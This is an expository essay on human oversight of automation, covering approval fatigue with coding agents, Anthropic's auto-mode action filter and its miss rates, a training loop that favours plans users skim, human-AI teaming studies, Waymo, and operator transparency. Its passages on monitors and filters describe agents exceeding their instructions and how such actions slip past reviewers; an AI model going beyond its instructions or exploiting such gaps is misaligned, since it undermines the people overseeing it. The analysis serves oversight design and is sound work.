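Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, or about 13 for every one they reject, and this repetition can make approval a habit. The high rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept an even higher share if nearly all the requests were harmless.

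Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the design of agents makes this worse, and summarised the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent is trying to finish a task while supervising the agent. To judge one request properly, the user may have to remember the plan, follow what has happened so far and foresee what the requested action will do, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The supervisor also loses skill and attention through long use of automation, as in the plants Bainbridge described.

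They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent partly on which of its plans people approve. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than one that lists its own risks. Training then favours confident plans, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. This happens, without anyone intending it, whenever the plans users approve differ from those they would approve after careful review and the developer measures only whether they approved.

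The first part of the argument has better evidence than the second. Programmers report losing touch with the code they are supposed to review, and research on older kinds of automation suggests the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but don't measure it in a real product. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but users who switch from approving every action to interrupting selectively may already be adapting.

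Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Strategic friction.** Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, or must verify an action explicitly before the agent can take a risky step.
- **Decision design.** The agent asks only about actions that need human judgment and presents related changes together. Software checks whatever doesn't need judgment.
- **Behavioural monitoring.** The organisation watches for signs such as approvals that get faster while the work gets more complex.
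- **Training and exercises.** People regularly do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect.
- **Workload and scheduling.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
- **Role design.** Reviewers know the subject, don't profit from approving, and don't have output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Friction and decision design address information and time, training addresses competence, and role design addresses willingness to refuse. Monitoring can reveal that control has become nominal, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is also workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They recommend combining several remedies. However, people may dislike the remedies that work, since there is some evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

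### Choosing what to read

Decision design can make a very large difference when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions, of which 2 are harmful, and a reviewer who reads a harmful action recognises and stops it 90% of the time. On average:

harm stopped = harmful actions × share the reviewer reads × share of those the reviewer catches

A reviewer who reads a random 10% of the actions stops 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 harmful actions. Now suppose a filter flags 50 actions, which contain 80% of the harm on average, and the reviewer reads all 50. This stops 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, or eight times as many, for a quarter of the reading. Some alternatives are:

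| Arrangement | Actions read | Harmful actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random 10% | 200 | 0.18 |
| Everything, with full attention | 2,000 | 1.80 |
| Everything, but tired and catching only half | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Flagged actions only | 50 | 1.44 |
| Filter blocks everything it flags, with no reviewer | 0 | 1.60 |

Reading every action would be best if the reviewer could stay alert, but that is hard when only one in 1,000 is harmful. About one in 31 flagged actions is harmful, so a reviewer who reads only those has much more reason to keep looking.

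In the last row, adding a reviewer after the filter reduces the harm stopped from 1.60 to 1.44, because the reviewer can only confirm the block or let the flagged action through. But the reviewer can release the 48 or so harmless actions that the filter would have blocked. Whether the reviewer is worth adding depends on how much blocking those harmless actions would matter and how bad the harm is.

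Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code mostly replaces the human reviewer with an AI filter, which checks riskier actions and blocks those that seem to exceed what the user asked for. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the filter blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer approach. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

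In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of harmful ones, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. At those rates, if an agent took 2,000 harmless actions and 2 harmful ones, the filter would block about eight of the harmless actions and, on average, 1.66 of the harmful ones. The miss rate is uncertain because the test contained only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic recommends the mode over having no checks, but says it is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

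A filter also limits what the reviewer can catch. In the example with 50 flagged actions, 0.4 harmful actions on average never reach the reviewer. Reading another 100 actions, chosen at random from those not flagged, would stop only about 0.02 more harmful actions, but over many weeks it could reveal a type of harm that the filter always misses.

The reviewer's 90% catch rate needs checking too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output. If a reviewer caught only 12 of 20 planted errors among the flagged actions, a better estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, and the harm stopped would fall from 1.44 to 0.96. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the agent must not carry them out if the reviewer misses them.

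## Arguments for joint human-machine control and for full autonomy

If reviewers keep missing errors, an organisation can give them more time and better information, or it can remove them and let the machine run alone. The usual argument for keeping people involved goes like this:

1. The machine will meet situations it can't handle.
2. People can handle enough of those situations in time.
3. People can stay ready to do so.
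4. So a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires that people don't introduce too many errors where the machine would have been right. For example, a driver makes things worse by swerving to avoid a plastic bag that the car could safely have driven over.

Another argument for joint control is that a person must set the goals and answer for the results, even if the machine does every part of the job better. This argument rests on authority rather than skill, so improvements in machines do not weaken it, though they do weaken the argument from performance.

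### The Air Force's forecast and the "perfect five"

*Autonomous Horizons*, a 2015 report by the US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, uses both arguments. It forecasts that most applications over the following 30 years will be only partly autonomous, with machines gradually taking on more functions for longer periods.

Advocates of joint control argue that it performs better because automation is brittle, meaning that it works well in the situations its designers planned for and needs a person in the rest. Extending automation to more situations helps, but it also adds hardware that can fail and code that can contain bugs, and it makes the system harder to understand and predict. In a war, an enemy will also look for situations the designers never considered. People can contribute knowledge that was not built into the system and coordinate with other forces.

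Their argument based on authority is that military operations need command. Someone has to direct an autonomous system, at least at the mission level, and judge whether it succeeded.

However, the Air Force scientists thought a machine might have to act alone if the pilot was unconscious or out of contact, if there was no time to involve anyone (as with an incoming missile or a cyberattack), or if serious harm was imminent. In most other cases, they thought the operator should decide when to use the autonomy.

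David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, reached a similar view from history. In CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says*, he points out that the Apollo moon missions were first planned to be fully automated, with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, including the landings. Mindell says the digital computer made this possible by letting engineers build a less automated spacecraft and give the crew real control.

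Mindell told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. He concluded that the most automated technology isn't necessarily the most advanced, and that researchers should aim for a "perfect five" on the ten-level scale. Strictly, level 5 means the computer acts after a person approves. Mindell uses it more loosely for the middle of the scale, where people can turn on autonomy when it helps and stay involved.

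Mindell says his book has 30 to 40 examples, and that human judgment tempered the autonomy in every one. But the examples he usually gives are spacecraft, airliners, drones and deep-sea vehicles, which are expensive machines with highly trained crews whose wages are a small part of the mission's cost. By contrast, most lifts once had an operator, and almost none do now.

His more general reason is that full autonomy assumes engineers have completely understood the task and the environment before the trip begins. If full autonomy requires this, hardly any machine could achieve it outdoors.

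### Avoiding what the machine can't handle

A machine needs much less capability if it stays in a narrow operating domain and stops safely when something is wrong. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes autonomous trucks that shuttle between fixed points in a mine, day and night and in all weather. They drive so consistently that they would wear ruts in the road if their programmers didn't add some variation. Mindell also accepted this sort of case, and expected fully autonomous vehicles in well-controlled places like Disney World, college campuses and military bases.

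Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, explains why some tasks suit automation better than others. She borrows three kinds of behaviour from Jens Rasmussen and adds a fourth:

| Kind of behaviour | Example from flying |
| --- | --- |
| Skill | Keeping the aircraft on its heading and altitude |
| Rules | Finding the right procedure when an engine light comes on |
| Knowledge | Deciding whether to land on a river or try to reach an airport |
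| Expertise | Making such judgments quickly after long experience of things going wrong |

Tasks get harder to automate further down the table and as uncertainty grows. Steering is a skill, but it is easy to automate only if the sensors are reliable. According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings told a workshop that machines could fully take over tasks near the skill end, with people stepping in only when something broke. She wanted people in the loop where uncertainty was likely.

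Restricting a machine to a narrow domain removes a lot of uncertainty, but less on a city street than in a mine, where operators can keep strangers out. The machine also has to recognise when it is in trouble and be able to stop safely. A taxi can pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The first premise is therefore weak for closed sites and strong for places where the machine can encounter anything and has nowhere safe to stop.

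### When people are too slow

The F-16's ground-collision system shows that the second premise can fail completely. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). The jet fell from more than three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed "Two recover", but the student couldn't hear him. Less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground, the system rolled it upright, pulled it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off.

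The software had compared the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It prompts the pilot first and takes over only if nothing happens. Its designers gave it three rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority, so it should miss a rescue rather than endanger the pilot or interfere with low flying. The priorities are in this order because an unneeded rescue could kill someone or make pilots switch the system off. Shapiro reports that the Air Force's research laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure.

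Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. It also says the pilot can override the system, whereas the Air Force scientists said the pilot cannot intervene. If Lockheed Martin is right, the system isn't "full autonomy" in the Air Force's sense, but it still has to act without help when the pilot is unconscious.

Avoiding collisions with the ground is very well suited to automation because the ground doesn't move, the F-16 already carries a map of it, and the right response is nearly always to roll upright and climb. The pilot still does the rest of the flying, so the aircraft as a whole remains under joint control.

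People do better when they have a little more time and the problem is less familiar. Cummings compares two accidents from 2009. After birds knocked out the engines of US Airways flight 1549 over New York, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying for an airport. The aircraft's software helped by trimming the plane and calculating the best glide speed, which is hard for a pilot to maintain. On Air France flight 447, ice on the speed sensors produced false readings. The pilots couldn't cope with the uncertainty, and the aircraft crashed.

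The first premise held on both flights, but the second held for only one crew. The second premise is that people can handle enough of the situations that the machine can't, and two famous flights can't establish how often they do. Accident statistics aren't much better evidence, because they record pilots' failures more reliably than the small corrections that, as Mindell points out, never look like rescues because no accident follows.

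### Staying ready

The third premise is the weakest. Supervisors become inattentive, get out of practice and lose track of the situation. In pooled experiments, their performance after a failure tended to get worse as automation increased. Cummings adds that a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours.

So the first and third premises are in tension. There is a serious case for letting the machine run alone if it rarely fails, but then the people who are supposed to step in when it does fail are out of practice. They stay in practice if it fails often, but then nobody would consider letting it run alone.

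One way around this is to have the machine request help when it needs it, so that nobody has to monitor it constantly. The person who responds can be fresh and can practise on other cases. But the machine, rather than a person, then has to detect when it can't handle a situation.

### Does the pair do better than the machine?

Suppose a machine is right in a share m of cases. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share r of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share s of its correct answers. The change in accuracy from adding the person is:

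gain = (1 − m) × r − m × s

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person corrects half of its mistakes, the person can overturn up to 5.6% of its correct answers before the two together make more mistakes than the machine would alone. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.5%. As the machine improves, the person has to judge more precisely when to overrule it.

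Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results, in standard deviations, were:

| Comparison | Difference for the combination |
| --- | --- |
| With people alone | 0.64 better |
| With whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse |
| With whichever was better alone, where that was people | 0.46 better |
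| With whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | 0.54 worse |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people didn't help AI when it was already better than they were. Two tasks from one set of experiments make this easier to see. The AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
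| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 birds, but changed at least four of its correct answers to wrong ones per 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good way of telling when the AI is wrong.

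This is not necessarily a verdict against joint control. The comparison with "whichever was better" is strict, because someone setting up a system may not know in advance whether the human or the machine will do better alone. The experiments also measured average performance on a task, while people often want a human backup for rare disasters. And Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither the human nor the machine could do alone.

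In over 95% of the arrangements Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. These combinations did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, also showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may benefit because it divides naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

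The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the averages describe AI systems that are long out of date. The benefit of combining human and machine may well still depend on which is better alone. Zhou and colleagues' robot study fits this pattern, since the volunteers outperformed the robot arm and did better still when they traded control with it. De Winter's calculation about emergency steering also fits, since it has the car doing better alone than with a driver sharing the wheel.

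If the pattern holds, better AI moves more tasks into the group where giving a human the final decision does harm. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a system that correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. Microsoft didn't test the physicians and the system as a team, so the study gives a value for m but not for r or s. For physicians to improve on the system's 83%, the share of its mistakes that they corrected would have to be nearly five times the share of its correct diagnoses that they overturned. Some physicians might manage that, particularly if they made different mistakes from the AI, though the gap of 47 percentage points isn't encouraging.

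### What driverless taxis have done to the forecasts

In his 2015 interview, Mindell asked: "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" At the time it was a fair question. By June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its crash rates per million miles, set against a benchmark for human drivers, were:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
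| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

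The company publishes these figures about itself, but other researchers can check them against public crash reports. The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Although the count is small, the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The data provide an answer to Mindell's question for city streets. They also show that he was wrong about niches, since San Francisco is not a niche like Disney World. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The Air Force's forecast has held up better, partly because it covers military operations up to 2045 and allows for some fully autonomous functions before then.

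However, the comparison is with the average human driver, so it doesn't test the fourth premise. Nobody has run the same 271.3 million miles with an attentive person ready to take over. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo ran into the problem described in the first premise.

In November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department had already imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction zones in May.

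The same month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Cummings had written in 2014 that following a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. He had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

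An attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have avoided the closed lanes on Route 101, but Waymo says the incident caused no injuries or collisions. Putting a supervisor in every car to prevent such incidents would mean relying on thousands of people to watch a system that rarely needs intervention. Those supervisors could also interfere with a system that crashes far less than people do. Keeping the cars off freeways until they can recognise a closure seems better.

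SAE Level 3 cars, which ask their drivers to take back control when needed, are harder to defend than driverless taxis because they still depend on the third premise. Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT has accordingly had a narrow scope. The global rules of June 2026 may make more such cars easier to approve, but a driver who has been reading will still need just as long to understand the road.

### The people behind the driverless car

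Waymo's cars get help from people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistance staff answer specific questions from the car, and the car can use or reject the advice. The staff don't continuously monitor any vehicle. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote assistance staff never steer or drive its cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as an exception, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. Other companies allow more, including Tesla, whose staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Markey's office based on letters from seven companies.

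All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, but Waymo's own figures limit how much help its staff could have given. Seventy people on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend an average of less than 1.8 minutes on each ride. The cars clearly do most of the driving without help, but these figures don't show how many rides would have got stuck without the staff.

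Remote assistance counts as joint control in the broad sense, because a person sometimes affects what the car does next. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The worker had enough influence to cause the mistake even though the car could reject the advice.

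This is an unusual kind of joint control, however, because the worker doesn't share the steering and doesn't supervise in the usual sense, since nobody watches until the car sends a request for help. Of the roles Feng and colleagues describe for users of AI agents, the closest is the consultant, who supplies expertise while the machine leads.

The division of control also depends on how quickly a decision is needed. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and a US centre, and 250 to a centre abroad, and then the worker has to understand the scene. That is too slow to stop a collision that is half a second away, so the car must avoid crashes by itself. But at a blocked street, the car can wait a minute for an answer. If the connection fails, many of these cars are designed to pull over. Markey's office notes that this will work only if the car can find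 a safe place without advice.

Remote assistance solves the problem of vigilance, but it works only if the car detects when it needs help. The car may make an error without registering any uncertainty, such as mistaking a closed lane for an open one, and then nothing prompts it to call an operator.

### Who sets the goals

California's order also illustrates the argument from authority, because it shows that human authority can coexist with full autonomy in driving. Nobody at the Department of Motor Vehicles drives a Waymo car or approves its turns, but the department could decide where the whole fleet was allowed to go. It can lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

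Setting goals in advance isn't always enough, because goals change. The Air Force scientists give the example of a pilot who wants to abort a landing while the automation continues it. Both may be flying well, and making the automation more skilled wouldn't settle which goal should prevail. A person needs a way to change the goal during the flight.

The argument for joint control is strongest for decisions to use force. US policy in 2015 required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise human judgment. It also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets by themselves if contact was lost. Someone could support that rule even if they believed the weapon identified targets more accurately than soldiers do.

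Authority doesn't justify every human approval step, though. Someone who has to answer for a decision without the time or information to check it takes the blame without having control. Requiring approval can also make decisions less accurate. If an AI alone diagnosed patients better than a physician with the final say, a hospital that kept the physician in charge would be accepting more wrong diagnoses to keep someone accountable. That might still be right, for example because patients want someone to answer to them, but the hospital couldn't defend the choice on grounds of safety.

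### Which conditions favour which model

The cases differ mainly in how much time there is, what a mistake costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how new the situation is:

| Case | Time to act | Cost of a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Novelty | Suitable arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 about to hit the ground | Seconds | Very high | No | Low | The machine acts alone, and the pilot can override it |
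| Taxi stopped at a blocked street | Minutes | Usually low | Mostly | High | The car asks a person |
| Software that finds a benefit overpaid | Days | High | Partly | Mixed | A person with enough time decides |
| Taxi approaching freeway works | Seconds | Very high | No | High | Keep the car away until it can recognise the works |

The choice between joint control and full autonomy depends most on time, because a person who can't respond before the harm happens adds nothing. When there is enough time to respond, unfamiliar situations favour joint control, provided that somebody notices they are unfamiliar. In routine cases, the choice depends on whether the person can identify the machine's mistakes without overriding too many of its correct decisions.

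When mistakes could do serious harm, the better arrangement is the one that makes fewer serious mistakes, whether or not it involves a person. High stakes are often given as a reason to involve people, but they increase the harm from the machine's mistakes and the person's mistakes equally. They do justify more effort to find out which arrangement is better, and this is easier when actions are reversible. If someone can quickly restore a deleted file or repay a wrongly stopped benefit, the machine can act first and people can check a sample afterwards. The check has to come before any action that nobody can undo.

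The freeway roadworks are the hardest case because the situation is too unfamiliar to trust the machine, it leaves too little time to bring in a person, and a mistake could kill a road worker. More automation won't help until the car can recognise the roadworks, and a remote supervisor won't help if the car doesn't alert them. The remaining option is to change the operating domain, which makes trips slower for Waymo's passengers.

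## What operators need to see and understand

A remote worker who receives a question from a stopped taxi has to make sense of a street they weren't watching a minute earlier, and their answer depends heavily on what the screen shows. *Transparency* is how well operators can tell what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. It also matters to people who watch the whole time, because a driver can see the road perfectly and still not know that the car is about to brake.

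### Four things a display can show

Suppose a hospital's software prepares an order to halve the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, and a doctor has to authorise it. The screen could show four kinds of information:

| Kind | On the doctor's screen | What the doctor might not realise without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The dose is 500 mg, and an order for 250 mg is waiting | The patient will stay on 500 mg until someone authorises the order |
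| Reasons | The patient's kidney function has fallen by 40% since Monday | The result might belong to a different patient |
| Next action | The software will look at the kidneys again tomorrow and may propose another cut | The dose could fall twice in two days |
| Uncertainty | The fall appears in only one blood sample | A repeat test would be worth doing |

A display can provide one of these without the others. In the motorway car, a lit steering-wheel symbol shows the system's state, in this case that it is on. The driver can't tell from the symbol why the car has slowed down, whether it will change lanes, or that the cameras can barely detect the lane markings.

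An operator can also understand why a system acted without being able to predict what it will do next, or the reverse. The doctor may understand today's reduction but not know what will happen tomorrow. A pilot may know from experience that an autopilot always levels off a little early without knowing why. Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to display, because the software has to detect it first.

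### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted this kind of information into three levels. They worked mainly on military robots and based the levels on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness:

- **Level 1.** The system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2.** Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
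- **Level 3.** What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

The doctor's screen shows the waiting order, which is level 1 information, and the fall in kidney function, which is level 2. A forecast of how much of the drug will be in the patient's blood tomorrow, with a margin of error, would be level 3.

Endsley describes each part of situation awareness as building on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. An operator with very little time may only need the proposed action and its likely outcome.

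More transparency usually means more to read, so Chen and colleagues expected it to increase workload unless the computer took over some of the calculation or the designer combined the information into one picture. They also didn't expect it to increase trust in every case. A display that reveals that an aid is unreliable should make people trust it less. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which means trust that matches how reliable the system is:

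| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice is right** | Proper use | Disuse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse | Proper rejection |

Chen and colleagues also list the case in which an operator overrides wrong advice but then makes a different mistake. A doctor might correctly reject the recommended 250 mg and then order 750 mg. To avoid this, the doctor needs to see the patient's results as well as the flaw in the software's reasoning.

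### Being able to do something about it

The three levels only cover what the person learns from the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, also consider what each side can do with what it learns. They set three requirements for people and robots that depend on each other:

- **Observability.** Each side can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
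- **Predictability.** Each side acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- **Directability.** Each side can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

They build on earlier work by Terrence Fong, whose robot could ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. To answer well, the operator needs to see the camera picture (observability), know how long the robot will wait and what it will do after that (predictability), and be able to change the robot's route by answering (directability). The robot also needs to observe the operator, because it can't judge whether to keep waiting without knowing if anyone has read the question.

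Directability is the main thing missing from Chen and colleagues' levels. The benefits official whose objection the software saved as a comment had all the information needed but couldn't stop the mistake, and more transparency wouldn't have changed that.

Johnson and colleagues say designers should aim for enough of each quality, not the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The right amount depends on what each side relies on the other for, which interdependence analysis can help identify.

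### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A robot can also convey its goal by the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two qualities that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A *predictable* path is the one an observer expects when they know the goal, while a *legible* path lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early and confidently. For example, a scrawl in a diary is predictable to friends who know the writer's handwriting, even if they can't read it.

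Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Efficiency is measured by a cost C, such as the length of the path. As the robot moves, the observer estimates how likely each possible goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

S is where the robot started, Q is where it is now, and V is the lowest cost of getting from a point to the goal. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A goal becomes more likely when the path so far would be a sensible way to reach it.

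Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal, G*, over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm in front of a row with two cups, one 10 cm to the left of the hand and one 10 cm to the right. The robot is going to pick up the right cup. The cost is 0.2 per centimetre, and an observer initially thinks that both cups are equally likely. The hand can go straight to the cup, or it can swing out to the right first, so that it is 8 cm to the right after moving 10 cm forward, 12 cm to the right after 20 and 30 cm, and then comes back to the cup. The observer's estimates would be:

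| Distance forward | Chance of the right cup, straight path | Chance of the right cup, curved path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 87% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 94% |

If the four rows have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight path has a legibility of 0.60 and the curved path 0.69. The curved path is about 2.5 cm longer, so it is less predictable to someone who already knows which cup the robot will take. But it lets someone who wants the other cup reach for it sooner.

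Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some had to guess the goal of the movement, and scored higher for fast, correct answers. They scored 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the direct ones, where random guessing would give about 2.5. Others, who knew the goal, rated how well each path matched their expectations. The direct path did better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. Designers need to know what people expect of a robot to make it move predictably, but when the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

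Exaggerating a robot's motion to make its goal clear also has limits. If there are three cups in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, any swing to the side suggests the wrong cup. A very wide swing may make people think the robot is broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that people became less confident that they knew the robot's goal once the path departed too far from what they expected. The method therefore limits how far the path can depart from the expected one.

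A car's indicator serves the same purpose with less effort. It signals a lane change before the car moves sideways, so the car can follow the path people expect.

### Designing one screen

For the doctor who has to authorise the lower dose, these ideas lead to fairly specific requirements:

| Question | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| What to show | The patient's name, the current and proposed doses, the kidney results with their dates, and the most important doubt |
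| When | Early enough for the doctor to check the order and change it before the next dose |
| How much detail | One line of reasons, with the full history a click away |
| What action | Authorise, keep the current dose, enter another dose, or order a repeat test |

The latest useful time for a request can be calculated by working backwards from the deadline. If the next dose is due at 17:00, the pharmacy needs 30 minutes, checking takes 5, and a busy doctor may take 45 minutes to open a message, then the request has to arrive by 15:40. A request at 16:50 would technically leave the decision to the doctor, but the patient would get the old dose whatever the doctor decided.

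The results belong on the first screen because the doctor can check them independently. The conclusion "reduced kidney function" would look the same even if the laboratory had mixed up two samples. The screen should also show that the old dose will continue if nobody responds, which may be the more dangerous outcome.

When an alarm sounds, the operator needs to know what is wrong, how long it has been wrong, and whether the automation is already compensating for it, as when a car steers against the pull of a soft tyre. Chen and colleagues distinguish *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) from *reliance* (taking no precautions when it doesn't). Seeing the evidence behind an alarm helps operators decide whether to comply, but to rely on its silence they need evidence that it still works, such as the time of the sensor's last valid reading.

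### Recommending first or criticising afterwards

The dose software recommends a dose before the doctor has chosen one. It could instead act as a *critic*, which would wait for the doctor to enter a dose and warn only if something looked wrong. For example, it might warn that 500 mg is twice the usual amount for a patient with those kidney results.

A critic keeps the doctor practising and thinking about the case. The doctor also can't copy the software's mistake, because the software responds only after the doctor has chosen a dose. In the 1990s, Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested a critic with medical technologists who identify antibodies in blood samples. Those who had the critic made fewer mistakes than those who didn't.

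But a critic saves no work, and it doesn't help someone who has no idea where to start. It can also raise too many false alarms. If a doctor gets 5 of 100 orders wrong, and the critic flags 4 of those and 10 of the 95 correct ones, 10 of its 14 warnings are false alarms. The doctor may well start dismissing its warnings without reading them.

A designer who left out recommendations would give up measurable benefits. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of a series of missions. The students chose correctly 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without, and their correct decisions were about a second faster with recommendations. They were slightly worse at judging whether the system's other information was accurate (93% against 94%), which suggests that they looked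 at it less closely. That is a small drawback, although the experiment didn't include a critic.

Software that critiques a person's decision seems best when the person is competent, has time to form a view and is likely to make different mistakes than it does. Software that recommends a decision makes more sense when time is short or the person knows much less than it does. The two can be combined. For example, a doctor could enter a provisional dose before seeing the software's recommendation.

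### Does transparency help people notice failures?

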